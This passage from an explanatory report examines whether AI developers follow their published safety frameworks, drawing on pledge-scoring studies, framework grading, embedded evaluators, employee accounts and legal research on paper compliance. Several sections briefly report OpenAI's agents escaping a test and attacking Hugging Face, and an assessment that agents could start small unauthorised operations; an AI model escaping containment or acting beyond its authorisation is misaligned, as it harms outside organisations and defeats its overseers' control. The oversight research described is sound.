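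Congress could also remove the legal minimum. The White House recommended in March 2026 that federal law override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement to have a safety framework, as Gallagher notes. Zhang and colleagues write that an executive order generally cannot override these state laws without an act of Congress. Anthropic gave several congressional offices a draft bill that would have replaced parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that Congress should replace state law only in return for a very strong national standard, and that Anthropic would revise the draft to make the states' remaining role clearer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. If Congress passed a weak standard, every developer could lower its safeguards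 to the new minimum at the same time without breaking a promise that state law still enforced.

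## How far practice falls short of published norms

A company can leave a strict safety promise on its website for years without carrying it out. Sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. In the classic account, published in 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect them, then shield their daily work from those policies because following them would be costly or awkward. AI developers have an obvious motive to do the same, since customers and regulators look for a safety framework and delaying a model costs money. That motive doesn't prove they do so, and few outsiders have been able to compare a developer's promises with its conduct.

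### What decoupling is not

Suppose a developer promises that an outside team will test every model before release. Over two years it releases six models, the team tests one, and the promise stays on the website. That is decoupling. Small changes to the story produce something else:

- A vague norm: the developer promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Testing one model in six may be careless, but it breaks no promise.
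- An honest failure: the team tested five models and missed the sixth because a contractor withdrew at the last minute. The developer admitted this and arranged the test afterwards.
- A changed norm: the developer openly withdrew the promise before the second model was due for testing. Anthropic's removal of its general commitment to pause belongs here if, as the company maintains, no pause had yet fallen due.

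A vague norm needs better drafting, and a changed one needs public notice. Neither remedy helps with decoupling, where a company's practice departs from its published norms. Someone has to look inside the company to find that.

In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model for writing code. If the framework contained no such exception, the release was a breach. But the later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit, so these two releases don't establish a lasting gap between xAI's framework and its practice. The rule may have changed how xAI trained the later model.

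Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project, where Gallagher works, that its earlier evaluations still applied. It then said it had run additional ones. Outsiders did not have enough information to tell whether Google had tested the update late, thoroughly or hardly at all. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, was mostly about what OpenAI's framework required.

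### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues scored every company that signed the same set of eight voluntary commitments, rather than picking the worst cases, as critics naturally do. The Biden administration announced the commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

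The researchers took 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the pledge and applied each one to all sixteen companies, which gave 480 scores. They counted only information the companies had released by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. Ambiguous wording in the pledge caused much of the disagreement, and the whole group settled the remaining items.

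The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple came last with 13 per cent. Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own model to find faults | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the pledge listed |
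| Sharing information on risks | 53% | All sixteen belonged to a suitable forum, but only two documented sharing with government |
| Securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | 17% or 23% | No AI developer met all three indicators |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Many companies got full marks because they made neither |
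| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
| Researching risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection documented that their safety teams had real authority |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company documented helping the public to understand AI |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights because it treats Palantir inconsistently. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir gets no marks and 23 per cent if it gets full marks. Either way, it is the lowest of the eight averages.

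Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since even the later group had fifteen months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was a better fit for the first group's existing business practices, and their figures support this. Six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and those six averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the later group's average. Being a large developer seems to matter more than signing early, although Inflection is a single case and had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

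These scores measure public disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate document, but the company may have done the work without describing it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its model weights well also has a good reason not to publish its methods, since the details could help thieves.

A high score is just as easy to misread. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based on what it had published by the end of 2024. A year and a half later, its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The score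 was correct for the published material, but it could not show how well OpenAI would later contain its agents.

### Grading the text of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed how much twelve companies' frameworks commit them to do. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the company's decisions about them. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider" because it lets a reader predict what the company has to do.

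The median company scored 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI (33), G42 (24), Meta (21) and Google DeepMind (20). The other seven scored between 8 and 18 per cent. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for caution about its third place. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

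Low marks were partly inevitable, because the researchers held a new industry to standards that older ones had developed over decades. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. On governance it would have scored 75 per cent, against a median of 20. Companies could therefore write much stronger frameworks by copying one another, without waiting for new science. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which banks and manufacturers have long used.

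These marks assess companies' written frameworks, not whether the companies follow them. A company could score well with a framework its engineers have never opened, or poorly despite excellent practices. A high mark also doesn't establish that the promised procedures are good. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that defines a capability threshold clearly but sets it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Its framework would still score well on that criterion.

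### One promise under both methods

A developer's framework might contain this promise: "Every January, an independent auditor will check whether we followed this framework. The auditor will report to our board, and we will publish the findings within sixty days."

On Stelling and colleagues' scale, the promise might score 75 or 90 per cent for outside audit because it is firm and specific and gives dates. A developer that wrote "we may seek external review as appropriate" might score 10 per cent.

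Wang and colleagues' method would turn the same promise into three yes-or-no questions: whether the developer hired an auditor, whether the auditor reported to the board, and whether the developer published the findings. If the researchers searched two years later and found no evidence of any of these, the developer would score zero out of three.

The strong text and the zero are compatible. The developer may never have hired an auditor, or the auditor may have delivered a damning report that the directors kept private. An outsider can't tell which from either score. The third question is different because the developer had promised to publish, so silence is itself a breach. Promises to publish are therefore the easiest for outsiders to enforce, which may be one reason public reporting scored better than red-teaming in the White House study.

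xAI supplies a real example, though a messier one. Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually describes its tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. xAI published a card that August. Anyone who checked on the day of release would have recorded a broken promise, and anyone who checked two months later might have recorded a kept one.

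### What reviewers have seen inside

Detecting decoupling directly would require an independent party to compare a company's conduct with its own framework, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited and that no standardised external audits existed. Reviewers gained much deeper access to the companies during 2026, but they mostly assessed how dangerous the models were. Such assessments don't establish compliance, because a developer can break its framework without creating much danger or create a great deal while following a weak one.

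For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them hard to stop. The companies could not veto the report, but they could remove confidential details or leave the project without a public announcement. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers have supplied access and computing credits.

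A narrower review shows that private access can reveal flaws that a test of disclosure would miss. Anthropic would pass such a test, because it published one of its Risk Reports in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence. The miscount looks like an honest mistake, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

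METR could judge the report partly because it had seen material the public had not. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on an earlier review, for which Anthropic had shown it five redacted passages and a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

The investigation after the Hugging Face attack was closer to an inspection, but it was short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and one from another non-profit had six days on site at OpenAI. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six days may be enough to reconstruct one incident, but not to establish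 how a company usually behaves.

#### Assessors who stay

Longer visits began in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have Anthropic computers, desks and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't block publication, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may tell the public whether it thought the redactions were justified. Anthropic's evaluators with the least access, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need the company's approval before they publish.

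OpenAI's programme is more restricted. Sam Altman had also promised employee-like access, but the four organisations that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named in November have narrower tasks. An Apollo Research team will spend four months there studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff not on an approved list. OpenAI replied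 that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

One of Apollo's conditions limits its ability to report decoupling. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the condition, which bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team usually skips a required check. If the records are incomplete and OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But staff who skip a check often leave no record of it, so conversation may be the only evidence.

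#### Employees who speak out

Employees can describe habits that no document records. David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches. He resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the company was failing to take the care he thought necessary as it sprinted from launch to launch, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Few people were better placed to compare the framework with the company's practice, but Robinson's complaint was mainly about culture and the level of care. A company could deserve that criticism even if it followed every clause of its framework.

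The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations, two employees warned executives by e-mail that security during testing was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the report is accurate, the executives knew of the concern and put the schedule first. To call this decoupling, one would also need to show that the tests broke a specific published promise and that the practice continued for some time. California alleges much the same about OpenAI's culture, but no court has tested the claim.

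Insiders who speak publicly are a small, self-selected group. People who leave in protest write essays, while those who think the safeguards work well usually stay in their jobs, so public accounts can overstate problems. They can also understate them, because staff who fear losing their jobs may keep quiet. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the same week that Robinson resigned. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, they make other employees' silence harder to interpret.

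### What an outsider can infer

The table uses the earlier sample statement, "Our staff monitor every test of an unreleased model." It shows what someone outside the company could learn about that statement from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What an outsider can infer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A high grade for the framework's text | The company has made a promise clear enough to break | Whether anyone monitors the tests |
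| A high score for disclosure | The company has published an account of its monitoring | Whether the account is true or the monitoring works |
| A low score for disclosure | The researchers found no adequate account | Whether the company monitors its tests without describing how |
| An outside review of the company's risk report | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Practices that the report left out |
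| An embedded assessment | Whether staff monitored the tests that the assessors examined | Other tests, other months and anything the company redacted |
| An employee's account | What one person saw, or told managers | How common it was, and what colleagues would say |
| A serious incident | At least one safeguard failed | Whether failure was normal, and whether staff had followed the policy |

One reliable log of an unmonitored test is enough to disprove a company's statement that it monitors every test. Proving decoupling is harder because it requires the dated text of the promise and several months of records showing that staff regularly ignored it while it was in force. Proving that a company keeps its word is harder still. Assessors would have to choose for themselves which tests to examine, without telling the company in advance, because staff who know which test an assessor will check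 can make sure they monitor that one.

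## When courts and regulators accept paper compliance

Judges and regulators often have little evidence of a company's conduct except its written policy. If they treat the existence of that policy as proof that the company obeyed the law, the company has little reason to make the policy work.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term legal endogeneity for the process behind this, in which courts come to define compliance by the policies, offices and routine procedures that regulated organisations devised themselves. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on American employment law. If the theory also held for AI, a developer could win in court by producing a safety framework that its engineers had never followed.

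### From an ambiguous law to a judge's shortcut

The process has four steps:

1. Legislators pass an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but it did not tell employers which policies or procedures to adopt.
2. Employers respond with something visible, such as an anti-discrimination policy, an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure. These show attention to the law whether or not they change how managers treat people, which is why sociologists speak of symbolic compliance.
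3. Professionals spread the structures. Lawyers assure employers that a grievance procedure will protect them from liability, and later make the same argument to judges.
4. Judges begin to infer from the structures that an employer obeyed the law. Most federal judges have held leadership roles in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so the reasoning is familiar to them. Other employers read the decisions and adopt the same structures.

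Courts and regulators can accept paper compliance without anyone acting in bad faith, and some compliance structures do work. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) summarises research which found that hiring and promotion goals with timetables increased the number of women and minority managers when someone held the employer to them. Diversity training and networking programmes did little. The theory is about judges who give an employer credit for having such structures without asking whether they are the kind that works.

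### Mentioning a policy and deferring to it

Suppose an employee claims that a company fired her because of her race, and the company has a grievance procedure. A judge can use that fact in three ways:

- Reference: the judge mentions that the procedure exists.
- Relevance: the judge treats it as bearing on whether the company discriminated.
- Deference: the judge infers from it that the company probably did not discriminate, without checking that the procedure works.

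A judge who treats an employer's procedure as relevant and then examines it acts properly, even if the employer wins. For example, Krieger and colleagues do not count *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997) as a case of deference. A teacher claimed that his school district had forced him to retire because of his age. The court examined how the district had applied its disciplinary policy, found that it had followed the steps properly, and ruled against him.

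They do count *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984). A federal appeals court held it against a dismissed employee that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless". The court also accepted that the hospital had dismissed him as part of a staff reduction, without asking why he was the only person to lose his job.

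The starkest example is *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), in which a federal trial judge acknowledged defects in a company's harassment policy but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do." The policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who in Leopold's case was the alleged harasser, and it did not promise to protect them from retaliation. Leopold argued that these defects made the policy ineffective.

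### What 1,024 court opinions showed

Edelman and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They took every fiftieth case from about 51,000 trial and appeals court opinions and replaced any that did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judges treated 45 types of structure, from harassment policies to formal evaluations.

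Deference became more common over the period. Trial judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. Appeals courts never deferred before 1980, but did so in almost 30 per cent of cases by the mid-1990s. These figures probably understate deference, because they exclude any opinion in which the judge took even a cursory look at whether a structure was adequate.

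Judges deferred most often when the plaintiff lacked clout, and when the law required them to decide something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. A company's handbook at least gives a judge something to examine when motive is hidden. Judges deferred less in hostile work environment cases, even though the Supreme Court had made harassment policies directly relevant to those cases in 1998.

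Krieger and colleagues used the same sample to find out who won. They estimated how each structure changed the odds that an employee would win at least part of the case, allowing for the type of claim, the court and the characteristics of the employee. The coefficient for each structure a judge deferred to was −1.10, which multiplies the employee's odds by

e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.33

If the judge deferred to an employer's compliance structure without examining it, an employee who otherwise had an even chance of winning anything would have a 25 per cent chance. If the judge examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would be 23 per cent (a coefficient of −1.19). An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had approved, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

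The association does not prove that deference caused employees to lose, because a judge who had already decided for the employer might cite its policy as a justification. Krieger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole association. It was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also persisted in a subset of 450 opinions on whether to end an intentional discrimination case without a trial, where judges must not draw inferences in the employer's favour.

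Some employees may also have given the judge no evidence that a procedure was defective, leaving the judge little to examine. This explanation is harder to rule out, and it would fit the finding about plaintiffs without clout, who can less easily afford to look for such evidence. The judges would then deserve less blame, but the employer would still have won with a policy that nobody had checked.

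### The same pattern in privacy law

Ari Waldman, a law professor, thinks the same thing has happened in privacy law. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives who sell compliance software, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's literature. He concluded that people were confusing "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" with obeying the law. His *Industry Unbound* describes the professionals who write a company's privacy policies, interpret the law for it and turn legal requirements into technical specifications. Engineers may therefore work only from the company's interpretation of the law.

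A regulator can also write an industry's usual practices into its orders. Some FTC consent orders have required a company to keep its encryption consistent with "industry standards". If the industry's usual encryption is weak, the company can comply with equally weak encryption. But engineers need some benchmark, and the industry's may be the best available. An agency that has checked the standard before adopting it is not deferring in Edelman's sense.

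Waldman's interviews show how symbols of compliance can replace protection, but not how often this happens. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* comes closer to measuring that. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that let companies send personal data from Europe to the United States. The researchers then examined more than 2,500 apps from the Spanish Google Play store and found that companies' privacy policies did not match where their apps sent data. They argue that studies based on companies' own reports may systematically understate how many break the law.

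Researchers can observe an app's data transfers by running it, but they have no comparable way to observe how a developer supervises its tests of an unreleased model. Anyone studying AI safety practice therefore depends much more on what developers report about themselves.

### Responsible Care and the nuclear operators

The chemical industry is a better test of whether a voluntary norm changes conduct, because American law required companies to report each plant's pollution. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care programme in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans viewed the industry favourably, down from 30 per cent ten years earlier.

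Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. One required members to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each chose its own target, and using less office paper could have counted. Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association with the chief executive's signature. No outsider checked the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes.

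In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster afterwards. In some models they improved more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with its own record over time, but this method depends heavily on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. It is therefore safer to say that the programme did not measurably help than that it did harm.

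The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions nevertheless fell by almost half over the period. A member could have truthfully reported large reductions and credited Responsible Care, and a regulator would have had reason to doubt the program's effect only after comparing members with non-members. The same caution applies when an AI developer publishes a framework and then reports safer models, since its rivals' models may have improved just as much.

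The study measured toxic releases but not worker accidents or emergency planning, which the codes also covered, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did. King and Lenox thought membership could serve as a "smoke screen", because it made good and bad companies look alike and let a company claim after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. This claim resembles the custom defence that an AI developer might use in a negligence case.

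They contrast this with nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and its teams inspect members' plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could not order a plant to close, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which carried out inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

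Peer inspection was therefore only part of the explanation. There were few utilities, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company lost less by being frank with the others. AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely, and an engineer from one might learn valuable secrets by inspecting another's tests. Independent evaluators avoid that problem, but the White House Accord does not give them a regulator to report to.

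### Whether hypocrisy gives critics leverage

A published norm can also be used against the company that adopted it. If a company says that it monitors every test, critics only have to show that it didn't, without first arguing that monitoring is important. Even an insincere safety framework is useful if the political theorist Jon Elster is right about the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", by which people who appeal to principles in public come under pressure to act on them.

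Responsible Care offers some support. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to Lenox's research by pointing out that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Because Responsible Care had promised continuous improvement, its members had more to explain than companies that had made no such promise.

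The criticism may have contributed little, however. King and Lenox had themselves noted that industry leaders were publicly disappointed with the programme and that it was already moving towards outside verification. The September 2001 attacks had also given chemical plants an obvious reason to improve their security. And Lenox could show that members were falling short of the industry's principles only because the law had forced companies to disclose their emissions.

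The AI cases so far are mixed. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework, but the framework's ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defence. xAI's promise to share evaluation results was easier to check. The company later published the missing model card for Grok 4, though nobody has shown that it did so because of criticism.

A company can also avoid a charge of hypocrisy by openly lowering the norm first. Anthropic has withdrawn its general commitment to pause, so critics can now accuse it of withdrawing the commitment but not of breaking it. Accusations of hypocrisy are most effective for promises that would be embarrassing or expensive to withdraw, such as assurances to customers or to a state official.

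### How jurors might respond

Judges wrote almost all the opinions in this research, but a jury may decide an injury suit against an AI developer. No published experiment appears to have tested how mock jurors treat a developer's compliance with a safety standard. The closest evidence comes from 2013 work by Kaiser and colleagues, which Krieger and colleagues summarise. Participants read about hypothetical organisations, some with diversity structures. White people and men tended to think that the organisations with these structures treated women and minorities fairly, even when the description showed that those groups had done badly there. They also had less sympathy for people who complained of discrimination.

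Jurors might similarly be impressed by a developer's safety committee and discount evidence that staff ignored it. But the participants did not hear opposing lawyers argue about the structures, receive a judge's instructions or deliberate with others. Their own position may also have mattered, because the effect occurred among people from groups that diversity policies do not primarily protect. Jurors in a chatbot case, by contrast, may easily imagine themselves as the victim's parents.

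Other research suggests that safety paperwork does not always help a company with jurors. In an experiment that the economist Kip Viscusi published in 2000, people eligible for jury service were no more lenient towards companies that had analysed a safety risk before deciding to accept it. The analysis showed that the company had known about the danger, and a safety framework might do the same.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving mock jurors three versions of the same AI accident. In the first, the developer has no framework. In the second, it has one, but jurors aren't told whether the developer followed it. In the third, jurors also see records of skipped tests. Suppose the framework helped the developer in the second version. If it still helped in the third, jurors would be deferring to it. If it hurt the developer in the third, the argument from hypocrisy would be right,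 but only for plaintiffs who could obtain the records.

### What decides the outcome for AI developers

Both theories begin with a company whose policy is better than its practice. Officials are likely to accept the policy if they cannot see the practice, if they lack the expertise to judge it, or if the policy is too vague to violate. Critics gain leverage only if none of these is true.

Evidence from inside the company is the hardest to get. A state can issue subpoenas before it sues, while a bereaved family usually has to wait for discovery. In employment cases, courts deferred to paper compliance most often when plaintiffs lacked clout. Private plaintiffs may therefore face more deference in AI cases too, although nobody has tested this outside employment law.

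The official must also understand what the evidence shows. Most people can see the fault in a procedure that sends a harassment complaint to the harasser. A judge would probably also see the fault in a developer's rule that staff report safety concerns to the executive responsible for launching the model on time. Recognising that a monitoring system checks the wrong part of a model's output is much harder. An inexperienced judge may instead rely on a certificate or the size of the safety team, as judges in discrimination cases relied on handbooks.

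In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a precise rule allowed the court to check a company's stated reason for its decision. The company said it had refused to promote a woman because her husband also worked there and it had a rule against employing relatives. The court compared the rule with what the company had done for other people. It found that the promotion would not have broken the rule, that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that nobody had mentioned the rule to her until she complained. A judge could similarly check a promise to monitor every test by asking for the logs of similar tests.

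The employment findings may not transfer in other respects. Judges in discrimination cases usually had to infer a hidden motive, and a discriminatory dismissal can look like an ordinary one. Negligence depends on the developer's conduct, whatever its motive, and an injury suit begins with a visible harm that gives the judge a reason to doubt the safeguards. The laws also differ. The civil rights statutes did not mention grievance procedures, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a judge could not properly accept the document alone as proof of compliance. SB 813 lets a judge weigh an audit without having to defer to it, unlike a safe harbour based only on a certificate.

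Regulators therefore seem more likely to defer before an accident than courts are after one. An official reviewing a framework for catastrophic risk has no victim to ask about, and a developer with weak safeguards may go years without a serious incident. California's attorney general relied largely on OpenAI's own safety committee and policies in the 2025 agreement, and sued only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.
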